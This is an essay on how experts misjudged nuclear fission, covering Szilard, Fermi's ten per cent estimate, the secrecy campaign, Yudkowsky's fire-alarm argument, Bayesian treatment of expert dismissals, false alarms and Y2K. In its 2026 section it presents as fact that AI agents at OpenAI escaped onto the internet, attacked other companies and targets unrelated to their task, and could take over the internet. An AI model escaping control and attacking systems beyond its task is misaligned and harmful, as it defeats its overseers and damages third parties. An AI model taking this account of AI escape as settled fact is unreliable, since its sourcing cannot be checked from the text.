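Szilard dated his idea only to the time of the meeting, and did not say that it came the next day. He recalled reading about the speech in the newspapers and "pondering" as he walked the streets of London, until he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As the light changed, it occurred to him that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, if enough of it were in one place.

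Badash and colleagues describe a slower process. In their account, Szilard first went to see Rutherford in Cambridge and proposed a chain reaction without neutrons, in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely such collisions succeed. Szilard later told his friend Edward Teller that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office". Badash and colleagues suggest that this rejection may have led him to consider neutrons. If they have the order right, the next-day date is wrong, because a trip to Cambridge, a rejection and a new idea would not fit into a day. The earliest firm date is 12 March 1934, when Szilard began filing patent applications.

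Szilard had worked out what kind of reaction would be needed, but he knew of no reaction of that kind, so he had not refuted Rutherford overnight, as the neat timing suggests. When Grace asked about this in 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, replied that people often get very confused about Szilard's patent. It says that *if* some nuclear process starts with one neutron and produces more than one, then a chain reaction could release a lot of energy. It does not describe a fission bomb or reactor, because nobody had discovered fission.

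In 1934 physicists expected a neutron to make small changes to a nucleus, such as knocking out a proton or another neutron. Szilard's best candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, its nucleus was heavy enough to break into two helium nuclei and a neutron, and he thought a passing neutron might trigger this. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. The patent also relied on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons, and on reactions that would have released little or no energy. According to Wellerstein, no experiment supported any of it.

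Szilard wanted about £2,000 to hire someone to test all 92 elements. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money for him and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. This skepticism was reasonable. The historian Weart points out in *Scientists with a secret* that British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. Some of the physicists also suspected that he was after money, since he kept filing patents.

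Nobody can say what the £2,000 would have led to. A search through every element would eventually have reached uranium. But when Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, they must have split some of it, and they mistook the fragments for new heavy elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that she offered no proof and had little influence.

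The popular story also leaves out that Szilard gave up. In 1938 he spent two weeks in Rochester, New York, experimenting with indium, the last element that had looked promising, and found that neutrons did not split it. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned his patent to keep it secret, and asked to withdraw the patent. That month Hahn and Strassmann found the barium. Szilard heard about it in January and hurriedly cabled London to cancel his letter.

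Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", and wonders whether a visionary is just a crank who later turns out to be right. In Wellerstein's view, no one in 1934 had a good reason to think the idea would work. When Szilard learned of fission, he immediately understood its importance because he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years.

### Fermi's ten per cent

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, goes straight from the London street in 1933 to Szilard approaching Rabi, and Rabi asking Fermi whether chain reactions were real. More than five years passed between these scenes, during which chemists discovered fission. Fermi was giving an opinion on that discovery, then only a few weeks old, but a reader could easily think he was dismissing Szilard's idea from 1933.

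Szilard recalled asking Rabi to tell Fermi that the work should be secret, because uranium very likely gave off neutrons when it split, and this might lead to a chain reaction and to bombs. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", so he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and then of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was hardly remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

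The claim that Fermi was 90% confident comes from this conversation. The subtraction is correct, but "90% confident that it was impossible" sounds like a settled judgment, whereas Fermi was guessing at a quantity nobody had measured. Teller told Web of Stories that at the very end of January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released additional neutrons. Fermi's "Nuts!" was also a reply to a demand for secrecy, which he disliked on principle, so it may have expressed his view of censorship as much as his view of uranium.

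It is hard to judge whether 10% was too low. Szilard had a good argument for a higher figure. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the two halves of a split uranium nucleus start out with too many, and some should escape. But a chain reaction needs more than one neutron per fission after subtracting those that leak away or are absorbed by other atoms. The Columbia group's first measurement gave about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look only just possible. One outcome cannot settle whether the estimate was too low, because about one in ten of the events that a forecaster gives a 10% probability should happen.

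A 10% chance of a bomb is still a serious risk, because the size of the harm matters as well as its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a German atomic bomb would have killed 100,000 people. A 10% chance of that means 10,000 expected deaths. Fermi's figure was only for the chain reaction, and a German bomb would have required several further steps, but even if these cut the chance to 1%, the expected toll would be 1,000. That would justify considerable effort to reduce the risk, just as people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely.

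Fermi took the physics seriously. According to one account that Weart cites, he estimated how large a hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. He set up an experiment to look for the neutrons, and in February a news agency quoted him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. But he resisted secrecy. Szilard thought that they both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst. Rabi's retort is a fair criticism of Fermi on that point, but it does not show that Fermi ignored the danger or thought he had ruled it out.

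### The attempt to keep fission secret

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He said that neutrons from fission might make bombs possible, that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, on other business, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published the news that fission releases neutrons.

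The Americans had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. Szilard's friends recruited one laboratory after another to the plan. Blackett and Cockcroft promised British support. Bohr doubted that anyone could make a devastating bomb or keep such a secret, but agreed to go along. According to Weart, the plan mainly lacked French consent.

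The French refused in April because they believed in open science and needed to publish first to get money for research on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. In addition, an American news release had wrongly presented the French result as a confirmation of work in Washington, so the French thought the secret was already out. The Washington group had actually detected different neutrons, which emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction.

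Joliot-Curie and his colleagues did not expect their work to lead to a bomb soon. The bombs that physicists then imagined would have needed tons of natural uranium, and nobody had seriously considered separating enough of its rare isotope, uranium-235. Weart judges that they were entirely correct about bombs of that kind.

Their second paper appeared on 22 April and reported 3.5 neutrons per fission. The accepted figure is about 2.5, so the French had made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper still convinced many physicists. George Thomson alerted the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their own authorities in two letters. Soviet physicists may have reacted similarly.

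The popular story usually leaves the secrecy campaign there, but Szilard carried on. In 1940 he held back a paper of his own on reactors and talked Louis Turner of Princeton out of publishing one that described, without Turner realising it, the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he gave way when the head of his department asked too. Carbon can slow neutrons down in a reactor if it doesn't absorb them. German physicists measured its absorption badly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. They would have seen their mistake if Fermi had published his measurement. In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks he had stopped American publication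 of sensitive results without government help.

### The letter to Roosevelt and the British report

In the summer of 1939, Szilard first planned to have Einstein write to the Queen of the Belgians, whom Einstein knew, because Belgium controlled large amounts of uranium in the Congo. That plan led to the letter to Roosevelt, which people still cite as an argument for building a dangerous technology before an enemy does.

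The letter's effects were small. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, with a modest budget to test whether reactors or bombs were feasible. Wellerstein told Grace that Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs already knew about fission and used the letter to get the president's attention, and that another part of the government would probably have formed a similar committee anyway. By about 1941, the American view was that reactors would probably work and that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

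British scientists changed that view. In 1941 a group of them, the MAUD Committee, concluded that a bomb was too hard for Britain to build but might not be very hard for the United States. In September a cabinet committee took evidence on the report for five days, as its secretary Denis Rickett told WGBH's *WAR AND PEACE IN THE NUCLEAR AGE*. Its chairman was Hankey, to whom Rutherford had spoken about ten years earlier. The British also sent the report to Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Lawrence about the results, and they pressed the case in Washington. Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research, took fission work away from Briggs's committee and sped it up. By late 1942 it had become a project to produce bombs.

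Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, says a badly run and poorly funded committee lost three years, half the length of the war. The United States spent about $15 million in those three years and $1.8 billion, 120 times as much, in the next three.

### Three assessments of Szilard

Grace wrote a 72-page study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. People had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk, and MIRI wanted to know whether this was true. Because MIRI warns about AI, it had an obvious reason to hope that it was. MIRI's *New report* lists five conclusions and states that nobody had separately checked them.

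| Grace's conclusion, from MIRI | Wellerstein, to Grace | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and its possible importance in the conflict with Germany | The central idea was good, but many of the ideas around it were wrong | Landau had the idea in 1934; after fission, three others reached it within about a week |
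| The 1934 patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military | It mainly kept Szilard interested in the problem | Szilard kept the idea secret because of its military uses |
| He got many results withheld, until Joliot-Curie's publication set off several national programmes | The 1939 campaign had modest success, but led to lasting institutions of secrecy | After April 1939 nobody could contain the news |
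| He probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind for other reasons | Not discussed | The Germans apparently never considered the kind of uranium bomb that works |
| The Einstein letter alerted Roosevelt, but its committee did not cause the later acceleration | The timetable would have been much the same without the letter | The committee held the programme back until the British intervened |

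The three largely agree, and none of them supports the claim that Szilard's letter started the Manhattan Project. MIRI's summary is probably too pessimistic in saying that the secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie. The carbon measurement and Turner's paper were withheld later, and may have mattered more than anything withheld in 1939.

Ord's point about the single week reduces the value of Szilard's foresight. Szilard was more than five years ahead of almost everyone, but once fission was public, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction almost immediately. Szilard lost the rest of his lead when he caught a cold after going out in the rain in Princeton without overshoes. He spent a week or ten days in bed with a fever, and in that time Fermi had the same idea and discussed it at a meeting in Washington.

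### What hindsight removes

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, affects which parts of a record people repeat. One passage in Szilard's 1934 application names uranium and thorium as elements that might sustain a chain reaction. He chose them because they give off alpha particles, which showed that they were unstable, and his main candidate was beryllium. The passage looks astonishing when quoted alone, and a reader who knows about Hiroshima notices the uranium and skips the beryllium, the imaginary particles and the letter of December 1938. Wellerstein complains that most histories leave out Szilard's errors and missteps, and says that the visionary patent appears only "if you filter out all of the wrong and confused parts".

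Retellings also make the sceptics sound more certain than they were. They keep Rutherford's "moonshine" but omit his "present knowledge", and they recast Fermi's ten per cent chance of a chain reaction as ninety per cent against one. Both changes make it easier to divide the people of the 1930s into those who foresaw nuclear energy and those who did not. Szilard and Rutherford in fact agreed that no known reaction would work, but disagreed over whether it was worth looking for one.

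The historical record supports some of the fission story. Rutherford predicted that useful atomic energy would probably never come, and he was proved wrong within ten years. Szilard saw in 1934 that a chain reaction could make a bomb, and he organised a system of secrecy that may have hindered Germany. Rabi was right that a ten per cent chance of a deadly outcome is not remote.

The historical record also shows better than the popular version how quickly an expert's reassurance can become obsolete. When news of fission reached California in January 1939, Oppenheimer produced a theoretical proof that it could not happen. Luis Alvarez, who had told him the news, showed him the pulses on an oscilloscope a few hours later. Badash and colleagues report, from Alvarez's recollection, that within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should release neutrons, and that he was soon talking about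 bombs.

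## Vindicated warnings, false alarms and the choice of cases

People who argue about a technology that does not exist cannot settle the matter by looking at an oscilloscope, as Oppenheimer and Alvarez could, so they often ask how reliable experts and alarmists have been in the past. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known attempt to draw a lesson from the record of past experts.

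### The fire alarm essay

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke gradually entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. When all three people were real students, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Everyone was trying to look calm while checking whether anyone else was worried.

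According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. He could not remember a single alarm in his life that had turned out to be a real fire. He argued that AGI would produce many warning signs but nothing that worked like a fire alarm. Someone would be able to explain away every sign until an AGI was running, so anyone who put off safety work until the danger was generally accepted would start too late.

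Yudkowsky's historical evidence is mainly two cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was supposedly 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, though he was guessing at something nobody had measured, and he produced one three years later. Yudkowsky concluded that "decades away" usually means only that the speaker can't see how to do it, which feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. He granted that many people who said "decades" were right, but thought they would have said it even if the breakthrough had been close.

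He also argued that a field's progress depends on what its best-informed team knows, and almost everybody else knows less. Fermi knew all the latest results, so three months before the Chicago pile ran, he no longer thought a reactor was remote. A physicist outside the project would have had no reason to change his mind. Researchers also tend to judge the future by the difficulty of their present work, although their tools keep improving. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was about five years.

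The essay's best evidence may be a conference panel at which most of the prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers: emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60% on the schemas. A few months later a paper reported about 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction. The panel had been much more confident about the next few decades than about the next two years.

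Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, led by Grace, who wrote the study of Szilard. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, and they said 121 years. Yudkowsky thought this gap showed that people were producing numbers without a model behind them. But the second group had first given dates for several particular jobs, so they may have wanted "every occupation" to come later than all of them.

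### The alarm of 2026

Yudkowsky illustrated his argument with a scenario of the last years before AGI, which he called implausibly specific. In it, sceptics still point out that no AI writes computer-science papers or holds a sensible conversation, and the heads of major research groups still publish articles calling it foolish to fear extinction. By 2026 AI could write such papers and hold sensible conversations, and the heads of the largest laboratories were issuing warnings.

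*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 people at leading AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Meanwhile, AI agents at OpenAI had escaped onto the internet. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a look back at the year since the book of that name appeared, dates the first escapes to May and the first attacks on other companies to July. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits his resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety.

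A few days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in the OpenAI incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk agreed within an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI by half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by seven in the evening.

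Many people did not share the alarm. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but noted that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, wrote that other forces were still pushing for acceleration, and Berkowitz saw no similar shift in China. In October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained of alarmism without solutions, though Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reported that Bessent wanted a joint system with China to warn of AI incidents.

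Yudkowsky had ruled out only a sign that everybody would recognise and accept, and the events of September 2026 did not meet that very demanding standard. Ordinary fire alarms work even though some people stay at their desks, because enough people leave to make leaving normal. By this looser standard, September 2026 came fairly close. The head of an AI company could say that AI was advancing too fast, and his main rivals agreed the same day. But they had not agreed on what "slow" meant, so they lacked the clear course of action that people have when a fire alarm sounds.

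One of Yudkowsky's predictions looks wrong. He expected any general panic to start with something like a Hollywood film and to have nothing to do with how close AGI was. Amodei's reasons, an actual attack and a measurable change in the speed of research, may be bad, but they are about AI.

Amodei said he had waited because a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yudkowsky's argument shows that people who wait for general agreement may wait too long, but not that a year gained in 2023 would have been as useful as a year gained in 2026. But if Amodei's own estimate is right, waiting for models worth studying left the industry only six to twelve months to organise a slowdown, which it had never attempted before.

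### How much an expert's dismissal is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to test the claim that "decades away" sounds the same whether or not it is true. Call a technology "near" if it will work within ten years, and "far" if it will take longer or never work. In odds form, the rule is:

odds of "near" after a dismissal = odds before × P(dismissal | near) ÷ P(dismissal | far)

Suppose experts dismiss 80% of near technologies and 95% of far ones. A dismissal is then only weak evidence that a technology is far off, because it multiplies the odds of "near" by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84. Someone who thought near and far equally likely started with odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 0.84 to 1, or a 46% probability of "near". Someone who started at 20% ends up at 17%.

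Nobody has measured these two rates, and the answer depends on them:

| Experts dismiss this share of near technologies | And this share of far ones | A dismissal multiplies the odds of "near" by | So 50% becomes | Serious concern multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 46% | 4 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 34% | 10 |
| 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 17% | 16 |
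| 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 0.25 |

Yudkowsky in effect claims that the two rates are about equal until very late, so the multiplier is close to 1. If experts usually notice when something in their field is about to work, the multiplier is much smaller and their dismissals should be taken seriously. A dismissal is evidence that a technology is near only if experts dismiss near technologies more often than far ones, as in the bottom row.

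The Wright and Fermi examples are not enough to determine which row is right. They show that experts sometimes dismiss technologies that are close to working, so the first rate is above zero. Estimating that rate would require a list of technologies that worked and a record of what experts said about each one ten years earlier. Estimating the second rate would require a list of technologies that did not work, such as perpetual motion machines, but people rarely tell inspiring stories about those.

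Several dismissals are stronger evidence than one only if the experts reached their views independently. If each dismissal multiplies the odds by 0.84, ten independent ones would multiply them by about 0.18, lowering a probability of 50% to 15%. Ten experts who have read the same papers and agree with one another on a panel might provide little more evidence than one.

The last column of the table is more relevant to 2026. If experts dismiss 80% of near technologies and 95% of far ones, they are concerned about the other 20% and 5%. Their concern therefore multiplies the odds that a technology is near by four, which would raise a probability of 20% to 50%. Under these assumptions, concern is quite informative even though dismissal is nearly worthless as evidence. Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge gives more weight to concern from the people running the leading laboratories, since they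 are among the few who know how far the work has got.

Commercial motives of the kind Sacks and Karpf suspect weaken a company head's warning as evidence that a powerful technology is near. If company heads would warn in 60% of cases when one is near, and in 40% of cases when it is not, because warning attracts investors or regulations that suit them, then a warning multiplies the odds that the technology is near by only 1.5. A warning that goes against the speaker's commercial interests is harder to attribute to such motives. According to Berkowitz, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That statement is better evidence than a post agreeing with Amodei, unless OpenAI had other reasons to wait.

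### Which stories people remember

We know about Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away because he told the story in a 1908 speech, when he was famous for flying. An inventor who correctly predicted that something would take fifty years would have had no such story to tell. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we remember are not typical.

The bias from retelling only some cases can be very large. Suppose that experts dismiss 1,000 warnings and that 50 of them come true. Writers keep retelling 25 of those 50, because a scoffing expert who turns out to be wrong makes a good story, but only ten of the 950 warnings that came to nothing. Even if every story is accurate, a reader who knows all 35 will find that the experts were wrong in 25 of them, or 71%, when they were actually wrong about 5% of the warnings they dismissed.

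Collecting more stories doesn't help if they are selected the same way. A hundred famous dismissals would make the 71% figure more precise but bring it no closer to 5%. A list made before the outcomes were known, such as all the predictions in one journal in one year, would help.

Warnings of human extinction are an extreme case of this selection problem. Every one so far has been wrong, but anyone able to check the record would find the same thing, however dangerous the past had been, because a correct warning would have left no one to check. The record is therefore less reassuring than it looks, though it still counts against anyone who named a date.

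### Coffee and the opposite argument

People who think the fear of AI is exaggerated point to experts' past warnings about overpopulation or global cooling, say that the disasters did not come, and conclude that AI will be the same. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander responded to a version of this argument about coffee, which alarmed kings and queens centuries ago but turned out to be safe. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*, he said this made no more sense than arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

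Alexander assumed that intelligent people must mean something better than this, and tried to work out what. They might mean that most technologies turn out well, but overpopulation and global cooling are not technologies. They might mean that the world never ends, but those warnings were about mass deaths rather than extinction, and plagues and wars have killed large numbers of people.

Alexander then realised that he had once liked an argument with the same form. The AI researcher Stuart Russell tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard to warn against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. A hostile listener could summarise this as "one thing was possible, therefore superintelligence is possible". Alexander had trouble finding a difference between Russell's argument and the coffee argument.

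Either story shows only that such a case can happen. A story might also work as a reminder of many similar cases that the listener already knows. The coffee story brings to mind the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and the Rutherford story brings to mind everyone who said that aeroplanes could not fly. But tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin are reminders that people also ignore real dangers. For such reminders to support a conclusion, someone would have to show whether needless panics or ignored dangers are more common. Alexander suspected that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible.

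He also considered whether one story could be weak evidence, to be added to others. This depends on how the speaker found it. An example picked at random from all past warnings would provide a little evidence of how warnings usually turn out. An example that the speaker went looking for provides almost none (a likelihood ratio of about 1), since a determined person could find a false alarm whether false alarms made up 10% or 90% of all warnings.

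This objection defeats the coffee argument and nearly defeats the strong versions of the Rutherford argument. Alexander added that coffee was not a good example anyway, because rulers had complained that coffee houses bred revolution, and coffee-house politics did contribute to revolutions in England and France.

Some sceptics argue without historical examples. *The Rage of the AI Guy*, an essay attacking excitement about AI, calls the expectation that tomorrow will be more or less like today "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". That is true for a single day, but even a small daily chance of change adds up over years. If each day has a 99.9% chance of being like the one before, the chance of ten years without an exception is 0.999 to the power of 3,650, or about 3%.

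### Choosing the cases to compare

Each side of the debate about AI has a reference class that supports its view. People who worry about AI compare it with inventions that experts wrongly dismissed, while those who are not worried compare it with panics that came to nothing. AI belongs to both classes, and to many others, such as software, weapons and technologies that companies exaggerate to investors.

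Sometimes the two sides use the same episode. Lind cites Covid as a panic, while the blog essay *On AI Doom* cites it as a danger that people failed to take seriously. In 2019 the United States had 12 million N95 masks in stock and would have needed an estimated 3.5 billion in a serious outbreak. On 26 February 2020 the head of the World Health Organization declined to call the disease a pandemic, because the word might cause unjustified fear. Two months later half the world was under orders to stay at home. Covid involved several warnings, and each writer has picked a different one. Both are right about something, since a government can underreact in February and overreact later.

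*On AI Doom* also tries to check the claim that people have always expected the end of the world. It lists nuclear war, recombinant DNA, the Y2K bug, black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, runaway climate change, and the fear that an atomic explosion would ignite the air. It sets most of these aside because they never threatened extinction or never worried experts for long. Only nuclear weapons remain, and the writer does not find them a comforting precedent.

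Laplace's rule of succession can show how much this pruning matters. It estimates the chance that the next case will be a catastrophe as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where s is the number of catastrophes in n past cases. None of the six fears on the list ended humanity, so the estimate is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. With nuclear weapons alone, it is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. A sceptic who adds 94 failed prophecies from preachers and newspapers gets 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty, even though they involve no disagreement about what happened in the past. The rule is much too crude to use on AI, since it assumes at the start that every possible rate of catastrophe is equally likely.

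No choice of reference class is neutral. A narrow class has too few cases, even if they resemble AI, while a broad one has plenty that may have nothing to do with it. A writer can state the criteria for the class before looking at how the cases turned out, and explain why each criterion should affect the outcome. Whether experts in the field shared the fear is a reasonable criterion, because experts usually have relevant knowledge, but whether the warning sounded like science fiction is a poor one for either side to use.

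Even in a well-chosen set of past cases, the rate of disaster depends on what people did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the builders' choices change the risk. The same was true of past technologies. If earlier warnings led people to take precautions, the low rate of disasters is partly due to those warnings.

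### An attempt to count false alarms

Critics of regulation often claim that governments waste money on imaginary dangers. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* and found that only four were real false alarms. Hansen and Tickner later presented the results for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

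Their test has two parts. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it. Later evidence must then have shown, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for which it means a confidence of 67 to 95%. The other 84 cases failed for various reasons:

| Category | Example | Why it was not a false alarm on this test |
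|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Acid rain | It did damage some sensitive forests |
| "The jury is still out" | Mobile phones and brain tumours | The evidence of safety was not strong enough |
| Unregulated alarm | The MMR vaccine and autism | No regulator acted against the vaccine |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Nuclear power | Critics counted radiation near plants and left out waste |
| Trade-off between risks | Nitrites in cured meat | Nitrites can form carcinogens, but they also prevent botulism |

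About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and about another third were still unresolved. The four genuine false alarms were an American effort to plant extra corn in 1971 against a blight that did not return, warning labels on saccharin, the reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976.

This is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and websites, and a third of the supposedly imaginary dangers were real. It is much weaker evidence for Hansen and Tickner's broader conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers. Finding four false alarms among the 88 doesn't establish what share of all warnings were false, because the 88 are only the cases critics chose to complain about. The editors of the agency's reports, in turn, chose their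 cases because the dangers had been ignored. They asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, but they did not systematically survey such cases.

The test also makes false alarms hard to find. By the chapter's account, large studies showed that the claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism was false. It still does not count as a false alarm, because no regulator acted on it, and the alleged link between coffee and pancreatic cancer is excluded for the same reason. This rule makes sense in a study of overregulation, but it leaves out some of the best examples for someone asking how often frightening claims turn out to be wrong. It is also difficult to show that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. If half of the undecided cases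 proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about nineteen, or more than a fifth of the 88.

The swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 shows that acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts argued that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and that epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, with another due in 1977. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

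One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control opposed waiting because he thought distribution would then take too long. He had a precedent for this too, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks.

The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented a loss that large, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above 3.5%. If it would have prevented only half the loss, the threshold was about 7%. These thresholds leave out the harm from the vaccine, which would raise them, and the deaths a pandemic would have caused, which would lower them. The experts were wrong about what would happen, and their historical patterns were poor evidence,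 but a 10% chance of a pandemic would have justified much of what they did.

### Y2K and other harms that did not happen

The hardest cases to count are those in which people took precautions and then little went wrong. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read the year 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, books such as *Time Bomb 2000* and *The Millennium Meltdown* predicted chaos. Companies and governments checked and repaired their systems, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures.

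Much of the public decided that Y2K had been a hoax. *On AI Doom* takes the middle view that the danger was exaggerated but many systems would have failed without repairs. It puts the cost of those repairs at $300–600 billion, without giving a source. Spending on that scale shows that people took the problem seriously, but not that they were right to do so.

We also can't tell from the quiet New Year whether the danger was real. We would expect very few failures if the danger was real and the repairs worked, but also if there was never much danger. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and people who look back at that night tend to keep the beliefs they already had.

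Better evidence comes from systems that nobody repaired. Some countries, including Italy and Russia, prepared much less for Y2K than the United States and also had few serious problems, which suggests that much of the American spending was unnecessary. But software companies sold their repaired products all over the world, so a business that did nothing may have received the repair in an ordinary update. Countries that relied less on computers also would have suffered less from failures. The faults that programmers found in testing are more direct evidence, because they show what a particular system would have done without repairs.

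The verdict also depends on which warning we judge. The warning that some programs would get the date wrong was true, but the warning that civilisation would collapse was almost certainly false, even without the repairs. Many claims about banks, power stations and payrolls fell between these two, and some of them were probably right. The same episode can therefore be listed as a false alarm or an averted disaster, depending on whether the compiler quotes the survivalists or the programmers.

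The warnings of September 2026 could end up in the same position. If the AI companies slow down and no swarm of agents takes over the internet in 2027, Amodei can say that the precautions worked, and Sacks can say that they were never needed. To tell who was right, we would need to know what the agents could have done without the precautions.

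## The nuclear chain reaction as a model of self-accelerating AI progress

Amodei wanted a slowdown partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Since 2008 Yudkowsky has compared this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, to the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. This comparison suggests that uranium and AI research share a mechanism, whereas the Rutherford story depends only on a similarity between two groups of experts.

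### What changes when k reaches one

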